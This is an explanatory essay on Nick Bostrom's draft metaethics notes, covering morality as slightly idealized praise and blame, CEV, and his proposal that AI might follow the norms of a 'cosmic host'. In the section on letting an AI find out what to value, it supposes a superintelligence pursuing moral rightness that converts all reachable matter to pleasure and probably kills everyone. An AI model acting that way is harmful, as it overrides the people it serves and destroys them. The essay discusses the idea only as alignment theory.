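# Nick Bostrom's "Base Camp for Mt. Ethics": moral norms, cosmic norms and superintelligence

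## What the draft is and what it assumes

*Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a set of 44 numbered notes on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Bostrom begins with ordinary social life, in which people get angry at one another and settle on rules about what deserves anger. He treats morality as a slightly idealized version of the praise and blame that people actually give. By the end, he suggests that humanity might build its AI to respect the norms of beings far more powerful than humans, if such beings exist and have norms. His later working paper, "AI Creation and the Cosmic Host" (2024), takes up that suggestion.

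Bostrom wrote the notes at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre he directed from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. The first page is marked "2022 DRAFT version 0.9", and Bostrom lists the piece as a working paper in his *Curriculum Vitae*, next to the 2024 paper. The abstract is a single line: "New theoretical ideas for a big expedition in metaethics."

The notes fall under eight headings, which run from a preamble and a genealogy of norms, through moral motivation, the position of the weak and the moral weight of pleasure and pain, to what Bostrom calls higher morality, meaning the norms of larger communities that contain ours. Some notes are one sentence long, and others branch into sub-notes three levels deep. The draft has no bibliography, and its only footnote thanks readers and an editor. It ends with ten questions for future research, some of which a finished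 paper would have answered, such as how Bostrom's view would look in the standard vocabulary of metaethics, what follows from it for AI, and how it handles infinite quantities of value. The tenth question mentions the "constitutive functions of mortality", almost certainly a slip for "morality".

In *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)*, a Clearer Thinking podcast episode of August 25, 2024, the host Spencer Greenberg asked Bostrom to describe his metaethical views. Bostrom replied that he had no good label for them. He described the 2022 draft as an attempt to outline one direction in which he was thinking, called it "kind of obscure", and said that it was not a proper paper but "more like some thinking notes". In the same answer he recommended a different idea, the moral parliament, for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. They imagine a parliament in which each theory has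 delegates in proportion to its probability, and then do what the delegates would agree on after bargaining. The draft is therefore one of several lines of thought that he keeps open, rather than his settled doctrine.

### Realism, antirealism and a doubt about the dispute

Moral realists hold that some moral claims, such as the claim that it is wrong to torture a prisoner for the amusement of a crowd, are true as a matter of fact. Antirealists deny this. Some think that moral sentences express disapproval and are neither true nor false, while others think that they are meant to state facts but are all false. Many realists also hold that moral facts don't depend on anyone's attitudes, so the torture would be wrong even if every human being approved of it. Philosophers disagree about whether the definition of realism should include this condition.

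In his first note, Bostrom suggests that the division between realism and antirealism may not match any natural division among the ways the world could be. Someone who understood ethics perfectly might still be unable to say which view is correct, or the answer might depend on small and partly arbitrary choices of definition.

Bostrom gives the reason in note 14, where he writes that realism may be true on some definitions and not on others, provided there are well-defined facts about how people would praise and condemn after slight idealization. Suppose two philosophers know everything about how a community blames its members, including how it would blame them if it corrected its factual errors. If one defines realism as the view that some moral claims are true, and the other also requires those truths to hold whatever anyone feels, the first will conclude that realism is true and the second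 that it is false, even though neither has any facts left to learn.

This is a fair description of some arguments in metaethics, but a stricter realist can reply that the question of whether a whole community could be wrong about cruelty, even after correcting its factual mistakes and thinking the matter over, does not look like a question about the use of a word. Bostrom gives no argument in the first note against the moral facts this realist believes in. He then builds morality out of people's responses, which in practice leaves such facts out, whatever he says about neutrality. He does leave room for them, or for something that might play their part, when he allows that a dissenter could be right against her whole community by the standards of higher morality.

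Bostrom does not take the looser kind of realism for granted either. In note 16 he counts cultural variation as evidence against objective morality, because open disagreement suggests a deeper disagreement that slight idealization would not remove. He thinks an even bigger problem may be that people's actual moral behaviour is incoherent or absent. On his account, then, whether a given society has well-defined moral facts is partly an empirical question.

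### Morality, law and custom

Second, Bostrom denies that a sharp line separates morality from law and custom. He thinks the three may be broadly the same sort of thing, and he distinguishes them mainly by how people enforce them. A guest who breaks the rules of a formal dinner meets disdain and feels embarrassed, whereas someone who cheats a friend meets anger and indignation and feels remorse. Officials typically write laws down and formal institutions enforce them, while morality is usually uncodified and people enforce it on one another through informal institutions and shared sentiment. Bostrom also describes a layer deeper than law and morality, made up of the abstract properties of arrangements that regulate conduct, and he says that the two stand in roughly the same relation to it.

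Bostrom infers that a society with perfect law covering everything would hardly need morality, and that technology may bring that condition closer. In parentheses, he wonders whether societies with good courts and stable states are already less moralistic than more anarchic ones. He cites no data and leaves the question open.

The obvious objection, familiar from David Hume, is that how people do punish one another doesn't settle how they ought to. Bostrom anticipates this. He grants that his approach "may seem to ignorantly blur" the distinction between describing norms and endorsing them, and explains that he does not start by taking the distinction for granted. This clarifies his approach but gives little reason to accept it. The word "perfect" illustrates the difficulty. A legal system might settle every dispute and still be unjust. If a perfect system must also be just, then recognizing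 one requires a moral standard, and morality has not become redundant.

Bostrom could reply that a critic of the law needs only a second set of norms, not a standpoint outside all norms. An opponent of slavery in a slave-holding country could appeal to what his neighbours already believed about cruelty or the worth of a soul. When a society has no suitable norms, the critic has to appeal to those of some wider community, and Bostrom's later notes on higher morality are about such communities.

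This assumption also matters because, if law and morality are one kind of thing, any stable arrangement that regulates conduct among agents could be a moral order, including an agreement among superintelligences in distant galaxies. A reader who thinks morality differs in kind from law will say that such an agreement is merely the law of the strong, which might give humans a motive to comply but could not make compliance right.

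### Letting an AI find out what to value

Bostrom's remarks on AI in the 2022 draft take up only a few lines and make little sense without an older discussion of what a superintelligence ought to want. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The central idea in that discussion is indirect normativity, which means giving an AI a procedure for finding out what to value instead of a list of values. An early form appears in Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in a journal in 2006. He argued that a superintelligence could do ethics better than human thinkers, to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit. People who were unsure how to judge an outcome could ask the machine to estimate how they would have judged it after very long deliberation, with better memories and more intelligence.

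The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute, set out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He starts with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not help him. Fred's volition is what he would ask for if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky wants an AI to work out the volition of humanity as a whole, and to do what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. The clause about the people we wish we were covers a harder case. Fred wants to kill a man he hates, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

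The AI should then act only where its predictions of these idealized wishes converge and different people's wishes agree. For Yudkowsky, agreement depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference of 60%. He also requires less agreement for the AI to prevent something than to bring it about. In his example, our remote future selves would very probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons that nobody alive could follow. He says this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

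Yudkowsky held his proposal about as tentatively as Bostrom holds his notes. Two days after writing the essay, he called it "already obsolete" because he had decided that these rules of agreement were part of a picture of a pleasant future society. He needed instead a starting process that could find out what humanity wanted and then let that replace the process.

Ten years later, Bostrom (2014) gave the general case for the approach in *Superintelligence*. He begins chapter 13 by supposing that engineers have solved the problem of control and can install any final goal they like. He argues that they would still probably choose badly. No ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong, and people in earlier ages were confident about practices that now look monstrous, such as cat-burning, which was still popular in sixteenth-century Paris. Even if the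 engineers happened to guess the right theory, they would have to settle its details. If pleasure is the only good, for example, they would need to know whether two exact copies of the same brain state contain twice as much of it as one. A wrong answer to a question like that could be catastrophic if it were fixed in the goal of a very powerful machine.

From this Bostrom draws the "principle of epistemic deference". A superintelligence's beliefs are probably more likely to be true than ours on most topics, so we should defer to its opinion whenever feasible. The argument is strong for questions that have answers, but weaker for disagreements about basic preferences, where there may be nothing to be right about and knowing more gives no special authority. Its application to ethics therefore depends heavily on the proviso in his earlier paper, "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit".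 Humans also keep the large decision of what question the machine is to answer.

Bostrom compares three ways of putting that question. One is CEV, and he worries about whose wishes it should include. If only living adult humans count at the start, and the AI acts only on broad agreement, an ungenerous minority could block protection for animals or digital minds (minds that run on computers).

A second candidate, which he calls moral rightness, is to tell the AI to do whatever is morally right and leave it to discover what that is. We would not need to decide whose wishes count or how much agreement is enough, and the AI would act well even if humanity's idealized wishes turned out to be odious. But the right action might be terrible for us. Suppose an action is right only if no alternative would yield a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then convert all the matter it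 could reach into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently, and since human brains do not, everyone would probably die.

Bostrom's third candidate, moral permissibility, was meant to soften this by having the AI choose, among the actions that morality permits, one that humanity's CEV would prefer. This helps if morality consists of a few basic constraints, but hardly at all if morality permits only the best action, in which case the pleasure-maximizing AI acts as before. Bostrom says he would be inclined to prefer an outcome in which the Milky Way goes to humans and other animals and the remaining hundred billion or so galaxies are used to maximize pleasure. He admits this implies that he does not always want the morally best outcome.

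The two moral goals need a fallback in case there are no moral facts for the AI to find, and the first note of the 2022 draft creates a problem for the book's fallbacks. Under the permissibility goal, the AI shuts itself down if moral realism is false. But if the truth of realism depends on how one defines it, so does the decision to shut down. Bostrom does add an instruction to follow the intended meaning, which would help if the designers had meant something definite. He was more exact about the rightness goal, where the AI should fall back on CEV, or switch itself off, if it finds no suitable "non-relative truths" about what is right. On the 2022 account, a single society's norms look relative to that society, so an AI with this clause might well end up running CEV unless some larger community supplies less parochial norms. Bostrom does not discuss this point in the draft.

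### From social norms to an aim for AI

In the 2022 draft, Bostrom first asks how norms arise within one society. He identifies its moral norms with the rules that would describe people's praise and blame if their responses were slightly idealized. He then observes that communities sit inside other communities, a family inside a profession or a town, and these inside a civilization. He conjectures that norms nest in the same way, perhaps all the way up to norms upheld by a "cosmic host", his name for whatever beings have the dominant say at the largest scale of existence. If such norms exist, they may bear on how humans should act. In note 41, he suggests that part of the goal in aligning AI could be to make it want to be a good cosmic citizen, one that complies with these norms.

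A person could accept the account of social norms and reject the conjecture, or accept both and still doubt that anyone should build an AI around them. Building such an AI also conflicts with what Yudkowsky counted as a merit of CEV, that humanity never hands its destiny to "an external god, even a humane external god". His AI would take its standard from idealized human wishes, while Bostrom's good cosmic citizen would take at least part of its standard from outside humanity, though Bostrom would also like it to cherish its parents and look after us in our old age.

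## Moral norms as slightly idealized praise and blame

Bostrom starts his account of morality with a person who wants to avoid trouble. She builds a mental model to predict when her treatment of someone would make him angry if he found out. She can also use it to spot occasions for getting angry herself. His friends may take his side, so she learns to predict their reactions too. As people in a group do this, they come to agree, openly or tacitly, on what deserves anger, and powerful or prestigious members have more say. The rules they settle on include a duty to punish violators, for instance by gossiping about them or leaving them out.

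Members will still argue over whether someone broke a rule and what the rule is, using evidence and logic but also calling in allies. Bostrom thinks moral philosophers can contribute by spelling out rules that people follow without stating them, or by proposing new ones. A philosopher who only draws out what the existing rules imply could in principle be doing pure inquiry. But facts and logic will not be enough to change a basic rule, and someone will have to build a dominant coalition behind the change.

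This process can leave a group with rules that harm it, even if its members' interests are weighted by their power. One way this happens is what Bostrom calls "norm invasion": a faction adopts a rule and spreads it by blaming selected people who break it, until others find it better to join than to resist. Some may gain from supporting a rule that is bad for the group because it makes them look good. A group can also misjudge a rule. "Help anyone in need!" may serve a small band well but become extremely demanding once its members read it literally or meet crowds of strangers they could easily help. Some groups then protect their bad rules by shaming anyone who mentions a drawback. Bostrom warns that many alternatives that look better would be worse, and he does not conclude that reformers are usually right. He offers no historical evidence for these claims, so it is hard to tell how often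 a norm exists because of invasion and how often because it benefits the group.

### How far to idealize

In note 12, Bostrom explains why he infers a society's moral norms from slightly idealized praise and blame. He doesn't use the rules that its members would state, because people misdescribe their own practice, or rules that fit every actual instance of blame, because those would include people's mistakes. He calls the amount of idealizing the extrapolation distance. He compares this to grammar, presumably because linguists also look for the system behind what speakers say and ignore their slips of the tongue.

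An invented case shows how the verdict can change with distance. During a hungry winter, villagers shun Marta because they believe she took two sacks of grain from the common store and sold them. In fact she took one sack and gave it to a starving traveller. At zero distance, the villagers condemn her for profiteering. If they learned what happened but were otherwise unchanged, they would no longer think her greedy, but they would still blame her because they think strangers have no claim on the village's grain. If they reflected for a million years, with far better minds and every relevant fact, they might decide that a traveller's hunger matters as much as a neighbour's, and praise her.

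On Bostrom's definition, Marta violated her village's moral norms because her neighbours would still blame her once they knew the facts. What they would think after a million years of reflection makes no difference. He gives two practical reasons for idealizing a little. A slightly idealized pattern of praise and blame is simpler than the full record of who got angry at whom, so it is easier to use for prediction. People who face blame can also often defend themselves by pointing out an error or an inconsistency, so it is useful to know which accusations would survive a reply. Neither reason supports idealizing much further. Marta can show her neighbours where the grain went, but she cannot give them a million years to think, and they will still blame her in the meantime.

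Both reasons explain why Marta would want to keep track of slightly idealized blame, but they don't show that such blame makes an act wrong. A prudent person in a superstitious town also learns what her neighbours consider bad luck, without concluding that they are right. Bostrom needs the further premise that "wrong" has nothing better to refer to than a pattern of this kind. He seems not to be firmly committed to this premise, since *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) mentions moderately idealized social norms as only one of several things that might make moral claims true.

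It is also unclear how much idealization counts as "slight". A respected villager can get a hearing and correct several mistakes, while an outcast may not get to correct any. If the amount depends on what people can realistically get their accusers to see, then power, which has already shaped the norms, also affects how far praise and blame are idealized.

People need some way to represent the norms they track. Bostrom calls the possible formats "value representors", and his list includes an act's consequences, its type (such as lying), its motive, and what an admirable person would do. He thinks many schools of ethics pick one of these and declare it correct, but he sees no reason to use only one. People also come to care about norms for their own sake through what he calls "intrinsification", in which they begin to value as an end something that was at first only a reliable route to later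 reward. Marta might therefore feel bound to admit taking the grain even though she expects her neighbours to shun her for it.

Whether the villagers would still blame Marta if they knew what she had done is a factual question, and the whole village could get it wrong. This is why Bostrom can call realism true on some definitions. But such questions may sometimes have no answer. Bostrom imagines a dissenter who disagrees with her community about right and wrong because her religion differs from theirs. She is right if, after a slight idealization, the community would accept her theology and reinterpret its norms to match. If the community would instead split into two roughly equal factions, there may be no fact of the matter.

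Philosophers call definitions like this one response-dependent, because they define a property by how certain beings would respond to it. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, accepts that such a definition may leave some actions neither permissible nor impermissible because the judges disagree, but he thinks this does little harm if there are few such cases. Bostrom's worry that people's moral behaviour is incoherent suggests that there could be many. Lewis (2009, first published two decades earlier), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defined values as what we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, so he had to say which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. Bostrom idealizes only slightly, so he mostly avoids having to describe ideal conditions, but he still has to say who "we" are when two communities meet.

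### Two communities that each demand everything

Bostrom supposes that community B has the norm "Favor blue people!" and community G the norm "Favor green people!" Favoring blue people could be right in B and wrong in G, much as members of different professions have different duties. The case becomes harder if each community holds that everybody ought to favor that community exclusively. When the groups meet, each will try to enforce its norm on the other, and it seems they cannot both be correct.

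If the groups live mostly apart, members of B can say that their own usage gives "ought" its meaning. It is then true that everybody ought to favor B, and also true that everybody ought* to favor G, where "ought*" expresses G's concept and interests few members of B besides anthropologists. Bostrom takes the function of morality to be roughly to harmonize social life, so in some cases B could also deny that the other group's rule is a moral norm at all, on the ground that it does nothing to serve that function. B cannot use this argument against a rule with the same structure as its own.

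If the groups are similar and deal with each other often, separate meanings become inconvenient, and Bostrom recommends treating the dispute as real. The correct view is then the one that would prevail after slight idealization, and if neither would, both are wrong. He does not say whether a view could prevail by having more supporters or only by argument. He also thinks the groups would do well to negotiate shared norms, at least for their dealings with each other.

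The suggestion that B and G mean different things by "ought" faces a well-known objection. Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, ask us to imagine that all humans, if they reasoned ideally, would converge on a moral theory that judges acts by their consequences, while equally sophisticated Martians would converge on a theory of duties. Some philosophers think that moral words get their reference as "water" does, from whatever regulates their use in a population. On that view, the human word "wrong" and its Martian counterpart refer to different properties, so a human and a Martian who seem to disagree about lying do not actually disagree. Yet if the two populations met, they would surely translate each other's moral words and argue about morality. Horgan and Timmons call the view chauvinistic because it ties the meaning of moral words too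 closely to one group's standards.

Horgan and Timmons first made this argument against other philosophers, using a planet called Moral Twin Earth in place of Mars. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), a blog post about the argument, describes the view they were attacking in terms very close to Bostrom's. On that view, "right" might refer to whatever properties of actions regulate our practices of praise and blame. The problem may also arise without Martians. Horgan and Timmons cite the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Robert Nozick, who disagreed about whether governments may spend money on welfare, even after what looked like full reflection on both sides. It would be odd to conclude that the two men meant different things by their moral words.

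Bostrom's talk of "ought" and "ought*" is open to the same charge. Letting convenience decide when to use it doesn't help, because whether two groups disagree should not depend on how often they trade. Giving the groups a shared meaning of "ought" avoids the charge but creates a logical problem. "Everybody ought to favor only B" and "everybody ought to favor only G" can both be false, but a claim and its denial cannot. Suppose humans say it is permissible to kill one person to save five, Martians say it is not, and neither view would prevail. Bostrom cannot call both views wrong, so he would have to say, as he does of the evenly split community, that there is no fact of the matter.

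Elliott and Isserow's recent reply to Horgan and Timmons, *Moral Kombat* (2024), may help Bostrom. They argue that people can really disagree even if they mean different things by their words and both speak truly. Their characters Sonya and Kano come from worlds with similar but distinct moral theories. Sonya says giving to charity is obligatory, and Kano says it is not. Sonya also believes people usually have especially weighty reasons, apart from self-interest, to give, and Kano believes they do not. These further beliefs conflict, and neither requires a specifically moral concept.

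Members of B and G could disagree in the same way about what everybody has most reason to do with a well that both communities need. This explanation works only if "reason" means the same in both communities. If Bostrom treated reasons as he treats obligations, the problem would return. Elliott and Isserow also mention philosophers who think the disagreement consists of conflicting attitudes toward the act. That view may fit Bostrom's account better, since he already describes B and G as trying to enforce incompatible norms.

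### What happens to the weak

Nobody in Marta's village speaks for the traveller. Even if the villagers knew he was starving, feeding him from the store would still be wrong by their norms. Bostrom raises the general problem himself. If powerful people have more influence over norms, and slightly idealized norms determine what is morally true, his view may come too close to Thucydides' maxim that the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must.

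He replies that norms protecting the weak can arise. An elite faction might strike a deal with the wider population to defeat a rival faction, or altruistic people might win support for such norms. Powerful people who care about the weak can use their influence to promote these norms, and they can spend their own resources to help even where no norm requires it. Higher morality may also demand some care for people who are badly off.

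Except for the appeal to higher morality, these replies describe ways the weak might be lucky enough to be protected. They don't imply that a community without protective norms is making a mistake. Vallentyne discusses the same difficulty for response-dependent definitions in general. If people in some society approved of torture for fun, a definition based on their responses would make it permissible there. Idealizing the judges until they are fully informed, rational and benevolent can reduce the problem. But Bostrom's slight idealization mainly removes clear errors and inconsistencies, so it wouldn't rule out the norms of a village that is well informed and consistent but cruel.

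Bostrom might try a narrower definition of a norm. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 essay on his cosmic proposal, counts a rule as domination rather than a norm if it holds only because a stronger party can impose it with negligible loss to itself. Under that definition, slaveholders could not create a moral norm merely by overpowering the people they enslave. But they could still have norms among themselves that gave enslaved people no protection, so the narrower definition would not help the victims much.

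Bostrom's remaining reply is that even if we had developed the norm "Might makes right", it might still not have been permissible to treat the powerless however we wanted. This is because "permissible" may be what Saul Kripke called a rigid designator, a term that designates the same thing in every possible world where that thing exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* gives the example of "Hesperus", a name for Venus. We still mean Venus when we use the name to talk about how things might have been. The phrase "the brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky" is not rigid, because it might have designated Mars if cosmic dust had obscured Venus. It doesn't matter what people in the imagined world call Venus, since we are describing their world in our language.

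Suppose that "wrong" works like "Hesperus", and that our actual norms have attached it to acts such as tormenting the helpless. We should then still call these acts wrong when we imagine a world whose inhabitants applaud the strong for them. The inhabitants may speak truly when they say "Might makes right", but they mean something else by "right".

Rigid reference helps the weak only if our actual norms already protect them. A community that lives by "Might makes right" could also use its moral words rigidly, and insist that the strong would be entitled to do as they please even in a world where everyone pitied the weak. Vallentyne also argues that if a definition fixes the relevant responses rigidly, wrongness no longer varies with people's responses. It is whatever feature of actions provokes disapproval in the fixed circumstances, perhaps the failure to maximize happiness, and the definition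 becomes a form of objectivism. That fits poorly with Bostrom's picture of morality as a continuing negotiation, although he allows that a community may occasionally fix some of its moral words rigidly. He does not seem to consider the point very important, because he ends by asking what depends on it.

Critics often object that views that base ethics on people's attitudes leave out the authority of morality. A bystander who tells soldiers to stop beating a captive is giving what Thomas Hobbes called a command, rather than expressing a preference or counseling them that they would regret it on reflection. She thinks she is entitled to give this command whatever the soldiers want. If morality consisted of each person's own idealized concerns, it would be hard to say why hers should bind them. Bostrom's account does better, because she can appeal to a norm of their common society that doesn't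 depend on her wishes or theirs. But if that society would still applaud the beating after slight idealization, her command has no moral backing unless the norms of some larger community support it.

Contractarians, who derive morality from terms that people would agree to, can answer more fully if they set up the agreement so that the captive could refuse. Bostrom compares his view with theirs in note 19. He replaces the single agreement with a process in which influence rises and falls, and he lets institutions, AI systems and even the parts of a person help shape the norms. This is probably closer to how norms form, but it doesn't guarantee the captive a veto.

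### Why suffering counts

Most people find it hard to deny that their own suffering is bad, other things being equal. In note 31, Bostrom tries to explain the force of this intuition without assuming it as an axiom. He compares the mind to a tribe of inner processes, and the conscious self to its village elder. The elder coordinates the tribe's plans and deals with other tribes. He is not physically strong, so the members follow him only while they trust him to manage their affairs. He can overrule a faction and rely for a while on the trust he has built up, but if he keeps displeasing influential members, they will depose him or make him change.

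In the mind, pleasure and pain exert much of this pressure. Bostrom pictures the self as a policy, a way of choosing actions, that an outer reinforcement process created and keeps adjusting. The policy can accept a low reward now for a higher one later, as when a person sits through an hour at the dentist. If it keeps choosing low rewards and nothing compensates for them, reinforcement changes or removes it. Selves therefore develop a robust tendency to give weight to pleasure and suffering, which Bostrom treats as reinforcement signals that we consciously experience. He grants that real selves are messier, since inborn drives, hormones and blood sugar also affect them.

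Human selves play a large part in creating the norms of human communities, so those norms tend to accommodate their need to avoid suffering. But a society might instead value personal freedom and leave its members to avoid pain themselves. It might also adopt norms that make people miserable because advocating them looks noble. A large gap between a society's norms and its members' strong desires creates what Bostrom calls "potential energy". A moral entrepreneur may find a way to release it through reform, and people would probably call the result moral progress.

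This is a plausible explanation of why people treat their own pain as a reason to act. A hedonist, who thinks pleasure is the only good and suffering the only evil, will say it omits what makes pain bad, which is how it feels. The explanation requires only that a signal shape the self, which an unfelt signal could also do. The explanation also applies most directly to the people who make the norms. Bostrom says the suffering of others may come to count because a community generalizes its norms or because compassionate members have enough influence, and Marta's traveller would depend on one or the other.

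## Cosmic norms and the case for a cosmic host

Marta's village lies in a larger country, which may have norms that the village lacks. Suppose most people in the country agree that nobody may let a stranger starve on the road. Then what Marta did was wrong by her village's norms but right by her country's. In note 32 of the 2022 draft, Bostrom conjectures that morality in general has this nested structure. He means that each community, small or large, can develop its own norms. This goes beyond the claim that moral codes contain both broad principles and narrow rules, which he considers trivial.

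A dissenter can therefore be right by higher morality if a larger community would accept her view, even though her own community would not. Bostrom expects the actual structure to be untidy, with overlapping communities and perhaps another level within each person, where competing parts of the mind have to reach agreement.

Bostrom places the cosmic host at the top, defining it as the entity or entities "whose preferences and concordats dominate at the largest scale". This scale includes any multiverse and whatever else exists. Candidates for the host include galactic civilizations, the operators of a simulation, superintelligences and gods.

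Human norms have only a short extrapolation distance. Bostrom thinks the host's norms may be idealized much further, perhaps as far as possible, because the host probably has superintelligence and can work out where very long reflection leads. In another sense the distance may be short, because the host's members may already behave as they think they should. Humans fall well below even their own standards, but the host may have had the time and ability to carry out the reflection that is only hypothetical for us, and to change its conduct to match.

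If so, nobody would need to decide how much idealization counts as "slight", which was a difficulty for the account of human norms. But living up to ideals is no evidence that they are good, since a contented tyranny could also live up to its principles. Bostrom mentions, but doesn't argue for, an "optimistic-looking" possibility that norms come to accommodate wills of every kind as extrapolation goes further.

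### Grounds for believing in a host

In the 2024 paper, Bostrom says there probably is a cosmic host, because it could exist in several ways. If we live in a simulation, somebody runs it. He takes this possibility seriously because of his simulation argument: if many civilizations become able to simulate histories like ours and choose to do so, simulated people will greatly outnumber the rest. The universe may also be infinite, which it is if its geometry is flat or open, it looks broadly the same everywhere, and it does not wrap around on itself. An infinite universe would contain infinitely many advanced civilizations. But Bostrom thinks other civilizations are "arguably not even likely" in the part we can observe.

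Some theories of cosmic inflation and string theory allow for vast numbers of other universes. A powerful god would also qualify as a host. Finally, humans might build superintelligences that later become members, which is the only case where the host's existence depends on us.

The chance that we live in a simulation may also depend on how quantum mechanics is interpreted. On the many-worlds interpretation, every outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch. Bostrom imagines a fair quantum coin that determines whether a simulator arises, who then runs vast numbers of simulations. Suppose there would then be a thousand simulated people for every unsimulated one. If only one outcome happens, each of us has about a 50% chance of living in a simulation. If both happen, in branches of equal weight, simulated people outnumber unsimulated people by 500 to 1, and the chance is above 99%. The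 50% figure assumes that a person's own existence is not evidence for worlds with more observers. Those who think it is, a view called the Self-Indication Assumption, have a further reason to expect a large and well-populated cosmos.

Together, these routes make it fairly likely that something much more powerful than humanity exists somewhere, but they provide much less evidence about what it wants. A god, a programmer and infinitely many civilizations that never meet could each satisfy the definition, and they would presumably want different things from us. If the only host is one that humans will build, its norms may be whatever its builders gave it, and deferring to those norms now would be circular. Bostrom writes that there "probably is" a host, but only that there "may be" cosmic norms.

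### How the host could agree, and reach us

A host can care about a place without controlling it. Bostrom gives the example of parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. They could legally inject the child with a serum that guarantees it, but they refrain out of respect for the child's autonomy, while still hoping. A simulator or a god might hold back for similar reasons, while distant civilizations might be unable to get here. Those civilizations could still influence us if they control something we care about and treat it according to how they predict we will act. We might also come within their reach later, by meeting them or by building a superintelligence that joins them.

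Norms also require the members to coordinate. In note 37 of the 2022 draft, Bostrom lists five ways this could happen. Civilizations may dislike the disapproval of others, who can condemn a type of act without observing each instance. Simulations may place some civilizations inside others and leave them unsure which level they occupy, so they have to consider who might be above them. Some civilizations may meet in physical space. A supernatural level of reality, or one beyond all simulations, might coordinate the levels below it. The fifth way is evidential cooperation, which requires no contact.

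Suppose two civilizations can never exchange a signal. Each can use one unit of resources on something the other values, such as protecting a kind of creature, and the other gains three units. Neither can reward or punish the other, but if the two reason in much the same way, a decision by one to give is evidence that the other gives too. Let p be the probability that the second gives if the first does, and q the probability that the second gives if the first does not. The first can expect 3p − 1 from giving and 3q from refusing, so it does better by giving whenever p − q is greater than one third.

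Agents should count this kind of evidence under evidential decision theory but ignore it under causal decision theory, since neither choice affects the other. A civilization that follows causal decision theory will therefore refuse. A very large universe helps because it is more likely to contain civilizations that reason alike, although its size does not make dissimilar civilizations more alike.

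In the 2024 paper, Bostrom adds that the members might not need to bargain, because they might already want the same things. Advanced societies with AI advisers and the technology to redesign themselves could converge on shared values. For all anyone knows, even civilizations that lose control of their AI might nearly all end up with AIs that have the same mistaken goal. He thinks the limited convergence among human societies so far is weak evidence against future convergence, since their material conditions are about to change profoundly.

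### The worker and the two managers

Bostrom uses an analogy to explain why people on Earth might have reason to attend to the host's norms, if it has any. He imagines a company in which only the junior manager can directly affect a worker, while the senior manager can directly affect the junior manager. The worker has to heed the junior manager, but also benefits from knowing what the senior manager wants, because this partly determines how the junior manager will respond. For example, a worker who knows that the senior manager hates missed deadlines can guess which excuses the junior manager will refuse.

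In the cosmic case, local society takes the place of the junior manager. But no neighbour, employer or government on Earth seems to answer to a cosmic host. Bostrom replies that local norms can depend on higher ones even if nobody currently tracks the higher ones. For example, Marta could tell her accusers that the village's rule conflicts with the country's. If they would readily accept this, then after slight idealization they would not blame her, and the rule is not a norm of the village.

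Bostrom adds that the argument will probably fail if it needs more than a short extrapolation. This severely limits it, because he has just suggested that cosmic norms require a very long extrapolation. Marta's neighbours may well know their own country's customs, but they don't know what superintelligences in other galaxies have agreed. The example therefore gives us a reason to care about the host mainly if the host has some power over us, now or later.

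The limit might be avoided if the norms, though abstract, have a short version that anyone can understand. Bostrom suggests "Loving kindness", or gentle benevolence toward earthly things combined with humility before higher ones. Villagers could accept an appeal to kindness without knowing any astronomy, but it would persuade them because they already value kindness, whether or not a host values it too. Where local and higher norms still conflict, he thinks we may need a diplomat's skills.

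### What the host might want

Bostrom thinks we can make some guesses about the content of cosmic norms. He suggests that we should not harm or disrespect local examples of things the host probably cares about, and that we should support cooperation that benefits everyone. We should also secure resources and later place them under the control of cosmic norms. He adds, with a question mark, that this might mean preventing existential catastrophes and building AI. Finally, we should be willing to learn, and be "compliant, peace-loving, industrious, and humble" toward the host.

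That the host favours mutually beneficial cooperation is one of the safer guesses, because nearly any group of agents that must live together would favour it. The host may also want compliance and contributions of resources, but a harsh empire would want the same from a province, so wanting them is little evidence that the host deserves them.

Humans may be entitled to some say in the norms. Bostrom supposes that anyone may contribute facts and arguments freely, but that a civilization which merely prefers certain norms has to draw on a budget of influence to promote them. It might earn this budget through its own strength or receive it under some cosmic welfare rule. Each civilization might get an allowance that it can use only to shape norms, or a generous member of the host might donate some of its own influence. Bostrom expects our share to be modest, because "the world is big and we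 are small."

A bumblebee that strays into a house is about as helpless before the homeowner as humans would be before the cosmic host. Bostrom says one good reason to save the bee is "to play C with the great unknown", where C is the game theory label for cooperating. He doesn't think this commits anyone to assigning the bee a value, multiplying it by the number of insects they could rescue, and devoting their life to rescuing insects.

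The bee will not repay the favour, but the idea seems to be that beings who are kind to the weak take part in a pattern that might also benefit them. On the evidential version, saving the bee would have to be evidence that much stronger beings spare us, and a person opening a window is probably very weak evidence of how a superintelligence would allocate a galaxy. Bostrom's refusal to multiply makes more sense if cooperation depends on a general disposition, which a person can show without rescuing every insect, but he does not develop this idea.

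Bostrom concludes that if cosmic cooperation has even a small chance of working, it is worth some investment. This is reasonable when the investment is as small as opening a window, but less so as it grows, particularly since different possible hosts might want opposite things. He also has a reason that does not depend on a host's existence: a future with no concern for the weak seems much bleaker to him than one with some.

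### Doubts about the premises

ukc10014, the online name of a doctoral candidate at Goldsmiths, University of London, examined the proposal in March 2026, in the essay that distinguishes norms from domination. The essay arranges Bostrom's assumptions as a ladder. Advanced minds must be rational in some useful sense. At least some of their civilizations must be able to coordinate at large scale and have stable preferences about the cosmos. Some of those preferences must be morally binding on us, or at least prudent to follow, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them.

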